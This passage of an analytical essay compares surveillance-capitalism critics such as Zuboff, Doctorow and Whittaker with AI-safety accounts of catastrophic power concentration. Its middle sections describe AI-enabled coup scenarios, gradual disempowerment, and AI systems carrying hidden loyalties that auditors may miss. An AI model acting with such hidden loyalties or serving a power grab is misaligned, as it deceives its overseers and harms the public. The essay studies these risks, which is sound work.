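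Doctorow thinks surveillance mostly helps advertisers find people. A company that sells cheerleading uniforms can now show its ads to cheerleaders, which is useful but doesn't change what anyone wants. This objection is somewhat persuasive because Zuboff relies on people in the industry. But "mind control" overstates her view, which requires only small shifts in what many people do.

Doctorow attributes this power to monopoly. In a thread published by Boing Boing (2020), he points out that people will believe a wrong answer from the dominant search engine because they look nowhere else. When four or five companies run an industry, they can easily agree on the laws they want, and they have the money to lobby for them. Apple decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state, without having to persuade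 iPhone owners of anything.

Zygmuntowski gives two cases to support his argument. Google said its shopping service gained visitors because its data-driven results were more relevant, but the European Commission attributed the gain to Google's unfair treatment of rival price-comparison sites. Apple introduced a privacy feature that reduced tracking by other companies' apps. Its own advertising business then grew sharply, so Apple gained power as surveillance fell.

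In CJR's *How can we fight surveillance capitalism?* (2020), which is based on an interview with him, Doctorow therefore calls for governments to break up the largest companies and block mergers that remove future competitors. He also wants them to make platforms work with rival services, so that someone could leave Facebook and still exchange messages with friends who stayed. He is wary of rules that are expensive to follow, because the largest companies can afford them most easily.

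Zuboff replies that a break-up might leave ten surveillance capitalists where there had been two. This seems to me the strongest answer to Doctorow, because competition alone doesn't remove the reason to collect data.

Ten companies selling targeted ads would each want to know as much as possible about their users. Doctorow himself observes that Google can spy on people without trapping them in its services, while Apple traps its customers and makes little of its money by spying. If companies can do one without the other, ending monopoly won't necessarily end surveillance.

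Surveillance also gives power without mind control. Doctorow grants that companies' files on people can be used against political opponents, which is close to Véliz's point. He also grants that targeted advertising helps swindlers find people who distrust vaccines and sell them quack remedies, and he complains that the United States has no federal privacy law under which people can sue. His case against monopoly therefore fits with a case against surveillance, as the security expert Bruce Schneier concluded when he wrote "I think it's both" in Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020).

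### The accounts compared

All these writers think that powerful companies still need people for something, though they disagree about what it is.

| Account | Source of power | Dependence on people | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuboff | Secret extraction of behavioral data | Needs their behavior as raw material | Outlaw the extraction |
| Couldry and Mejias | Treating human life as a free resource | Needs a constant supply of recorded life and work | Reject the idea that life is free to take |
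| Cohen | Legal rules that protect control of data | Needs courts and legislatures to keep the rules | Change the rules and rebuild regulation |
| Viljoen | Using some people's data to judge others | Needs enough of a group, but no one in particular | Democratic control of data |
| Véliz | Knowledge of people's lives | Needs their personal data | End the data trade and personalized ads |
| Morozov | Ordinary pursuit of profit, helped by the state | Needs workers, customers and unpaid content | Social rights and a cooperative internet |
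| Doctorow | Monopoly and control over devices and services | Needs customers who cannot easily leave | Break-ups, merger control and open platforms |

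## The case that AI could concentrate power catastrophically

AI-safety researchers worry that advanced AI could end the dependence on people that Zuboff and her critics all take for granted. Two of the best-known statements of this worry are the 80,000 Hours profile and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, but they are closely connected, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hadshar, who wrote the profile, works at Forethought, a research organization, and co-wrote its report. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours also named its research as one of the main influences on a ranking that puts extreme power concentration second among the world's problems.

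### Three routes to extreme concentration

Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. This is a demanding standard. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and more than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies. Even someone who seized control of the American government would not meet the standard, because that government doesn't make all the important decisions. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* mentions a less obvious case, in which a developer lets everyone use its AI but keeps almost all the economic benefit.

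Such a concentration could come from the automation of most human work, or from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace until one developer is far ahead of the rest. On automation, Hadshar cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Their date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests the answers were rough guesses.

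A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, treats the intelligence explosion as something that would amplify the concentration of power but isn't necessary to the argument. If AI does the work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, even when many AI companies compete. But millions of people own shares, so this shift alone would not leave a handful of people in charge. That would take something more, such as a runaway lead or a seizure of power.

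Hadshar describes three routes and expects them to work together. The first is a power grab, in which people use AI to take over an existing institution such as a government.

The second is economic. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and rarely rebel. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care. In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. A country that began with 60% of world income and grew by 20% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would have more than 99% after 28 years. It would have to keep its technology from spreading for much of that time, which is one reason 80,000 Hours calls this route speculative.

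The third route, which Hadshar calls "epistemic interference", is anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and acting together against it. AI companies might work in secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns would confuse people further. Hadshar considers this the least studied route and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration on its own.

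An invented story in the profile shows how the routes might combine. In 2032, an American president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's AI systems, which run on one company's technology, predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China pull ahead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, mostly made by the same two companies, and are told that the merger is good for the country. The president gives up. By 2035 the companies' executives could openly take control of the council, but they don't need to.

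In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Hadshar emphasized this kind of soft power more than robot armies. In the scenario Hadshar described, Americans might keep the vote, but parties would use biased AI to choose their candidates, and voters without jobs would pick whoever promised the largest payments from the state. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar said that extreme concentration of power would not be a serious worry if AI stopped improving at its current level. The argument is therefore about future systems that researchers expect, so evidence about present-day companies can support it only indirectly.

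The profile lists reasons it could be wrong. AI might not speed up AI research enough for one developer to pull far ahead, and existing laws might spread the gains. People might also hesitate to seize power with AI systems that could turn on them. Some concentration could even reduce other dangers, since a developer without rivals would feel less pressure to neglect safety. Remedies might also move power elsewhere. For example, closer government oversight would make it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for officials to do so.

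The hardest problem for Hadshar's argument is that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, and so has a reason to prevent it. The reply is that people may not recognize the danger in time, and that the few who might win have a great deal to gain. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend more on the third route than Hadshar's own description of that route suggests, because the other two would face enormous opposition if people could see what was happening and organize.

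### Why a democracy could have a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the first route. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who orders troops to surround parliament can therefore expect most of them to refuse.

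This protection depends on the soldiers. If AI systems took over their work, a country could keep its constitution, courts and elections and still lose the people who would have refused the order. That is why Forethought thinks established democracies are at risk. Three conditions would increase the danger:

- Leaders have AI workforces that are loyal to them personally. This could come about without any plot, because a head of state has real authority over the armed forces and may reasonably expect military systems to obey. The difficulty comes in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about which orders are legal.
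- AI systems have hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. In 2025, researchers could build only basic examples, which were easy to detect. Forethought expects detection to improve as well, but worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its systems.
- A few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Three rivals can keep each other in check to some extent, but Forethought expects fewer in future. It also worries about concentration within each company, because executives who replaced their researchers with AI would have nobody left to object or alert the public.

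Someone plotting a coup might not need to control much of an army. 80,000 Hours points out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon a few years earlier. A small force can win if no one else intervenes, but French troops restored the Gabonese president within days. Neither country was an established democracy, so the argument that a small force could take over an established democracy rests on reasoning about what protects those countries, with no past case to confirm it.

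Forethought also describes a slower route, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A leader could use cheap AI labor to watch more people, enforce neglected laws against opponents, and replace officials who might have refused to help. This scenario requires fewer assumptions than a military coup, because it doesn't depend on an automated army and elected leaders have dismantled checks on their power before.

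The recommended safeguards include training AI systems to follow the law, letting outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. A determined leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought answers that many people would seize power only if given an easy opportunity, and that powerful people should support safeguards now because none of them knows who will have that opportunity. The second reason weakens as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

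### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, nobody has to plot anything. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their labor and thinking.
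3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift far enough together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events. This would be an existential catastrophe.

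The first two claims describe the present, and the rest concern what would follow if AI replaced people. Competition is the reason to expect replacement. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear a rival that doesn't. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacement easier.

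The third claim is only that systems "might" drift, so the six claims together establish a possibility without showing how likely it is. The sixth also includes a value judgment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food and shelter, from relative disempowerment, in which they live comfortably but no longer decide where the economy is going. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could accept all their predictions and still deny that relative disempowerment is a catastrophe.

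The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which takes a different form in each system. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, so businesses produce mostly for people who earn money by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In culture, an ideology that ruined its believers used to lose the people who spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it whatever happened to its human followers.

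Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems, which could let government restrain business and public opinion restrain government, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes.

A remedy for people's loss of power in one area can also weaken them in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. The payments would keep people fed, but people would depend on the government for them, and the government would no longer depend on people's taxes. That would give it economic leverage over them. If it also regulated AI-made culture to protect the public, it would gain power over what people read and hear. More direct democracy would limit the government, but it would also leave policy more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

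Two works from 2026 look for this process on a smaller scale. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* places the main cause inside government. Once AI systems allocate public resources, institutions cut human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive. This could happen without competition from a rival company or country, so the original argument depends less on a race.

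*Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts from individual conversations with AI chatbots. Relying on an AI's advice is not disempowering in itself, but it becomes so if it distorts how someone sees reality or leads to value judgments that are not really theirs. Competition again links this to the larger argument. Teams of people and AI could beat all-human teams because they work faster, even when they make decisions that their human members would not have made alone. Researchers can measure harm to individual users today, but such harm doesn't show that a whole society is losing influence.

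### Many smaller harms and a collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a catastrophe in which nobody gains lasting control. The usual "decisive" account of existential risk involves a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. In Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* account, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

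In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments and made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments that might once have worked together are busy with their own crises, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

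Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that societies are now far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies around the world. Covid shows how fast a shock can travel, but most of those economies recovered, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and supplies. Her scenario shows how harms could make each other worse, but it gives much less reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild.

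The accumulative account has a practical advantage. If fake news, unemployment and insecure devices can add up to a catastrophe, reducing any of them helps, even if nobody knows which one would matter most. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different fields share information about growing weaknesses, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. The decisive kind of risk would still require centralized controls.

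### What surveillance and persuasion contribute

All four of these arguments include surveillance and persuasion, but in different roles.

| Argument | Outcome | Surveillance | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A small group makes all important decisions | Tool for holding on to power | Contributing cause, because it stops people from organizing |
| Forethought | A small group seizes a state | Tool against opponents | Tool for winning elections and discouraging resistance |
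| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence, perhaps to no one | Side effect of automating the state, which then makes protest harder | Side effect of competition for attention, and a tool for companies and states |
| Kasirzadeh | Society collapses | Cause, because it destroys trust and silences people | Cause, because it ruins public debate |

If AI turned out to be useless for manipulation and surveillance, a leader with a loyal automated army could still stage a coup. Companies could still replace their workers, and governments could still lose their reason to care about citizens, although people would find it easier to revolt. Hadshar's third route would rely only on secrecy and speed. Kasirzadeh's scenario would lose much more, because manipulation and surveillance are two of its main harms and cause several of the others. Her scenario is the closest of the four to the older critique,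 and she cites Zuboff, though only in a footnote about military AI.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labor that surveillance takes, although it did not create authoritarian practices. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, and a government that relies on so many people has to keep them loyal. With AI, a ruler may no longer need human watchers. For safety researchers, this matters at least as much as Zuboff's main concern, which is what companies learn about the people they watch.

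### Would people really let this happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most detailed recent criticism of the two gradual accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one worse. They leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. As a result, people in their scenarios do little to resist as society moves toward disaster.

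History makes it hard to believe that people would accept disempowerment by AI without resisting. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens highly skilled workers, who may organize better than the machine-breakers did. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and a movement of people who have lost jobs or freedom to AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which counts against the prediction that disempowerment would be global.

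The reaction could come before the technology. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction about AI could instead be self-defeating, because people who expect to lose control may act early enough to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to change how AI develops.

Jedlička's description of the two papers is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh writes that citizens resist surveillance and that governments respond with more of it, and her account allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, and that an automated security force could predict and shut down unrest. But Jedlička is right that neither paper examines how strong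 resistance might become or when it would succeed, which is a serious gap in arguments for a permanent catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues could best reply that resistance works because the powerful depend on the people resisting, and AI would remove that dependence. The writers' strike hurt the studios because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work AI can already do would do an employer very little harm. On this view, Jedlička's examples show that people can resist while they are still needed, and the outcome depends on whether they act before they lose that leverage. His idea of an early reaction gives some reason to hope they will.

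Differences between countries also offer limited reassurance. If Europe limited AI to protect jobs and the United States did not, Europeans might keep more influence over their own governments while Europe lost influence in the world. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people had the least power, so they think limits on AI need international agreement. This outcome is not certain, since a country that held back could also learn from the others' mistakes.

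Jedlička concedes that governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Successful resistance also wouldn't refute a warning that was meant to provoke it, since Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene. Jedlička's criticism most weakens the idea that the slide into disempowerment would be smooth, or that it is the most likely outcome if current trends continue.

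However, conflict may not make people safer. Forethought lists turmoil over job losses among the factors that make coups more likely, and expects leaders in a crisis to deploy AI quickly with few safeguards. A protest movement strong enough to interrupt gradual disempowerment could therefore give a president an excuse to declare an emergency.

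## The view that AI power is surveillance capitalism continued

Many critics of the internet economy hold the continuity view, which treats the power of advanced AI as a further stage of surveillance capitalism, or of platform power in general, rather than a new kind of danger. "AI is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand," Zuboff told the Spanish newspaper El País in December 2025 (Nagovitch, 2025, *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*). If this view is right, governments already know roughly what to do about AI. Zuboff also praised the European Union's attempts to curb big technology companies and urged it not to give in to pressure from Donald Trump.

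Zuboff has published less about AI than that sentence might suggest. Pobedonostsev's *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism* reviews a 2025 Russian-language book in which Zuboff's political conclusions are more alarming than in 2019. The publisher's description of her still untitled book (Zuboff 2027) presents surveillance capitalism and democracy as rivals for control of the digital century, and doesn't mention AI. The detailed argument comes from Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who runs the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app.

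### Whittaker's history of AI

*AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) starts in 1997, when the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the internet and put no limits on corporate surveillance. Subscriptions and publicly funded networks were viable alternatives at the time. The companies that started collecting data early used their advertising income to build the computer systems that processed the data.

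In 2012 researchers showed that AI techniques from the 1980s worked far better with a lot of data and computing power. Google and Facebook already had both. Google soon hired all of these researchers, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, whose earlier work they had built on. The techniques also improved ad targeting and news feeds, so they made money for the business that funded them. Whittaker concludes that AI is "an extension of this surveillance business model".

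She went further in a prize speech in May 2024, which the blog sarcozona reposted. She said only a handful of American and Chinese companies could build large-scale AI and bring it to market without outside help. She compared start-ups such as OpenAI to barnacles on the hull of a big technology company's ship, and called Anthropic "a kind of subsidiary of Google and Amazon".

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes a similar case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. In early 2023 a group of new companies seemed ready to disrupt the market, but two years later the main companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two start-ups that the large companies had backed. The report adds that the cloud companies, which rent out computing power, profit from the data-center boom even if the AI products fail. Whittaker co-founded the institute and is its chief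 advisor, so the report is not independent support for her view.

Put as an argument, the continuity view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The data, computing power and money behind AI came from the advertising platforms.
2. The same companies own AI, or control the companies that do.
3. AI extends the kind of control that those companies already had.
4. Therefore AI power is the same problem as before.

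### Did the platforms supply what AI needed?

The first premise is weaker for data than Whittaker makes it sound. The 2012 paper came from the University of Toronto. It used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that academics had gathered from the web, and two Nvidia graphics cards built for video games. It used no advertising platform's records of its users. Whittaker can still correctly say that the platforms were best placed to exploit the result.

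Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a Slate interview in which Whittaker says that companies trained their systems on data from surveillance "or some variant of the surveillance business model". For language models, that would have to include copying public web pages, which stretches the phrase. Doctorow shares much of her hostility to these companies but disagrees with her on this point. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he points out that search engines have copied the web almost since it began, and calls the practice good.

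The premise is more plausible for money and computing power. Google could fund AI research and data centers from its advertising profits for years before chatbots earned anything. But Amazon grew rich by selling goods and renting out computers, and Microsoft by selling software. Whittaker includes them because they provide services and infrastructure to surveillance advertisers. That definition is broad enough to cover Nvidia and electricity companies too, so it makes premise 1 true but leaves it doing little to explain where AI came from.

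### Do the same companies own AI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. After a reorganization in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of its business and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to the New York Times, but had no voting rights and no seat on the board. Neither start-up is a subsidiary in the usual sense, because Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI and Google doesn't control Anthropic.

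Whittaker is right that the start-ups depend on larger companies, but "subsidiary" overstates it, because a company can depend on another without being owned by it. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company with such large commitments can't easily defy its suppliers, but they need it too, because few other customers could take its place.

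Nvidia and DeepSeek are harder for the continuity view to explain. Nvidia sold graphics chips to gamers long before AI developers wanted them. The advertising platforms are among its biggest customers, but its power comes from making chips that rivals struggle to match, which doesn't require data on people's online behavior. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, came out of a hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips to develop trading programs. It is the clearest counterexample to Whittaker's claim that only the platform and cloud monopolies could build large-scale AI.

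In a February 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute, Whittaker argued that models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, don't further weaken the big companies. An open model still takes a great deal of data, labor and equipment to build and run, she said, and the large companies keep their distribution networks and their power to set technical standards. A hospital that downloads a free model, for example, still has to run it on somebody's computers. This is a good answer about market power, but it replaces the original claim about surveillance with one about infrastructure.

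### Does AI extend the same control?

The continuity view is stronger here, especially for AI agents. An agent that arranges a dinner with friends may need to read your messages, check your calendar and use your credit card. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker calls systems with this sort of access pervasive surveillance infrastructure. Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, reports that Whittaker thinks neither consumers nor businesses are ready for the privacy and security risks. Agents particularly worry her because encryption protects a message on its way from one phone to another, but an agent on the phone can read the message once the phone has decrypted it.

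AI models also produce new data about people by guessing, as the supermarket did about Maria's smoking. Whittaker's most serious example is Lavender, an Israeli army system. According to the magazine +972, it put people in Gaza on a kill list because their data resembled that of suspected militants. She calls this the logic of ad targeting applied to killing. The statistical step is much the same, but the data came from a government's surveillance of Palestinians, and Whittaker infers, without direct evidence, that the system ran on American companies' cloud computers. Lavender therefore shows that an army can use the same method as a shop, but not that the advertising business was involved.

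Measures against catastrophe can add to surveillance. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, says that AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). A company that wants to stop people from designing weapons with its chatbot has to check what they type. Marlinspike runs a chatbot, Confer, that lets only the user read their conversations. This protects the privacy of all users, including any who are designing a weapon.

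But Premise 3 leaves out the power to do without people, which is safety researchers' main worry. An AI system that writes a bank's software isn't watching or steering anybody, and the history of advertising doesn't explain why the bank then needs fewer programmers.

### From a shared origin to a shared problem

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A family that made its fortune from coal might use the money to open a bank. The bank's power would have come from coal, but closing the mines would no longer take it away. To get from a shared origin to a shared problem, the continuity view also needs the premise that AI companies would lose their power if they stopped collecting data about people's behavior.

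Zuboff's version of the argument depends on that premise. Whittaker and the AI Now Institute object to a few companies controlling the equipment everyone else relies on, however it was first funded, so their version is easier to defend. It is also closer to Forethought's worry that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, although Forethought fears a seizure of the state and AI Now mostly describes companies that already have too much influence over it.

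### If AI is weak, or a bubble

Some critics reject catastrophic scenarios for another reason: they don't think AI works well enough. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that no system has shown sustained self-improvement and that people designed every major advance between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

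The MMLU figures are poor evidence of a slowdown. By 2025 the best models were answering about nine in ten questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Progress has been fast on tests with more room. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure, on easier tasks, was about one hour. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. People still chose the tasks, so this is not the intelligence explosion that, according to the paper, nobody has seen. But it is no longer safe to argue that AI plays no real part in improving AI.

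Doctorow's case is more interesting because it explains why investors want AI even if it is bad. When a company runs out of new customers, it stops growing and its share price falls, so its executives need a story about future growth. Doctorow says their story now is that AI can replace workers. Bosses like this story because they suspect that the business would carry on without them but stop without their workers. He compares them to someone in the back seat of a car with a toy steering wheel, which AI would supposedly connect to the car. Doctorow thinks an AI salesman can persuade bosses to fire their staff even if the AI can't do the job.

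This is very nearly the safety researchers' argument, except for its last step. Doctorow and Hadshar agree that workers have power because employers need them, and that AI appeals to employers as a way to stop needing them. They disagree about whether it will work. Doctorow's view that it won't looks increasingly wrong in software, where agents now finish jobs that would take a programmer a day or more. He may still be right about jobs where success is harder to check.

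Whittaker also cites AI's failures. Mohan (2026), in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, reports her response to a CNN story that a chatbot used by American intelligence had invented details about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had prepared a military response. Whittaker says no system that does this deserves to be called superintelligent. That's fair, but a war between two nuclear powers would be a catastrophe even if it started with a chatbot's mistake. Her example fits Kasirzadeh's account, in which ordinary AI failures add up, better than it supports dismissing catastrophe.

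The claim that AI is a financial bubble is separate. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. Anthropic has since reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, with an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit the quarter before. Investors may still have paid too much, but a crash would not make the technology disappear. Google found its business model just after the dot-com crash. If AI Now is right that the cloud companies gain even when the AI boom fails, a crash could concentrate power further.

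None of this undermines the institute's main argument, which is that AI concentrates power whether or not the technology works well. Stronger AI makes that worry more serious, but it also makes it harder to call the worry an old one, since the old companies needed most of their workers.

### The charge of distraction

Some critics think talk of catastrophe does harm by distracting from what companies are doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that technology leaders market faulty products as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves to escape liability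 under existing laws. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea of AI catastrophe a story that the AI industry has imposed. According to Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, Doctorow wants people to be angry about monopoly without being blindly terrified of AI.

The claim that AI companies invented the idea of existential risk is wrong. Bostrom published a list of existential risks in 2002, thirteen years before OpenAI was founded. Companies may have found the idea useful since then, but that doesn't affect whether it is true.

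Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe. They were already more worried about immediate harms, and that worry did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only so much at once. It doesn't show whether catastrophic risks distract parliaments, where a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others.

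Researchers on power concentration can reply more directly that they are writing about the same companies the critics accuse. Forethought wants outsiders to audit those companies rather than let them regulate themselves. Kasirzadeh argues that reducing today's harms also reduces existential risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* even lists power concentration among the real, observable risks, and directs its criticism at predictions of a misaligned superintelligence. The distraction charge is therefore much weaker when applied to people who study who owns AI than to those who think only about rogue machines.

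Gebru's point about regulation still matters. If lawmakers believe that only a few companies understand the danger, they may let those companies write the rules. Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe could then protect the companies most able to cause one.

### Who cites whom

If the safety researchers had taken their ideas from the data critics, their papers would probably cite those critics. Two of the main texts hardly do, since *Gradual Disempowerment* cites none of the leading critics and Kasirzadeh cites Zuboff only in a footnote.

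Writers who see AI power as a continuation of surveillance capitalism also neglect work on AI safety. The 22 selected sources for Whittaker's history of the period from 1997 to AI cover encryption, advertising, race and surveillance, but include nothing on AI safety. *Humanity in the Age of AI* does cite Bostrom and other writers on superintelligence, but to refute them.

Whittaker does not cite Zuboff either. She relies mainly on the media scholar Matthew Crain for the history of the surveillance business. Since even a critic who plainly belongs to the same tradition can make the argument without citing its most famous book, a missing reference in a safety paper proves little.

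Some people have moved between the two camps. Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google, became known for attacking how social media companies compete for attention. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) introduces him as a leading AI safety advocate, and he now warns of an arms race in which companies and countries compete for supremacy instead of building guardrails. He could plausibly have carried ideas about competition from one camp to the other, but his career doesn't show that the researchers who wrote about coups or gradual disempowerment got their ideas from him.

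## How far targeting and AI persuasion change what people do

Zuboff's theory, and to a lesser degree Hadshar's, depends on machines being able to change what people do. Since 2010, researchers have tested this in experiments on between 900 and 61 million people.

### Counting only the sales an ad causes

Suppose 15 of 1,000 people who see an ad buy the product, and so do 14 of 1,000 similar people who never saw it. The ad caused one sale. Crediting it with all 15 overstates its effect, and better targeting can make the overstatement larger, because many of the people most likely to buy would do so without seeing an ad.

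Choosing at random who sees the ad makes the two groups alike in other respects. But with only 1,000 people in each group, the difference between 1.5% and 1.4% of them buying is one sale, which luck could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, an experimenter needs about 220,000 people in each group. Platforms can run experiments this large whenever they like, while outsiders usually need a platform's permission.

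Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested the effects of eBay's search ads and published the results in 2015 as *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. When eBay stopped paying two search engines for ads that appeared when people searched for "eBay", 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free results. The economists then turned off eBay's other Google search ads in about 30% of American media markets for 60 days, and sales fell by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from no change. They estimated from this experiment that the return on these ads was minus 63%, whereas a simple comparison of spending and sales had given a figure of more than 4,000%.

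The ads brought in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regulars who already knew the site. A little-known shop might gain much more from such ads. Still, a large and sophisticated advertiser had badly misjudged what its ads achieved. This supports Doctorow's suspicion of the industry's boasts.

### Facebook's experiments on its users

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 others saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw nothing. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, plus or minus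 about 0.33. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

Facebook therefore needed data on people's friendships but not on their personalities. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it. The second number is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect per friend across a huge network. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found an increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

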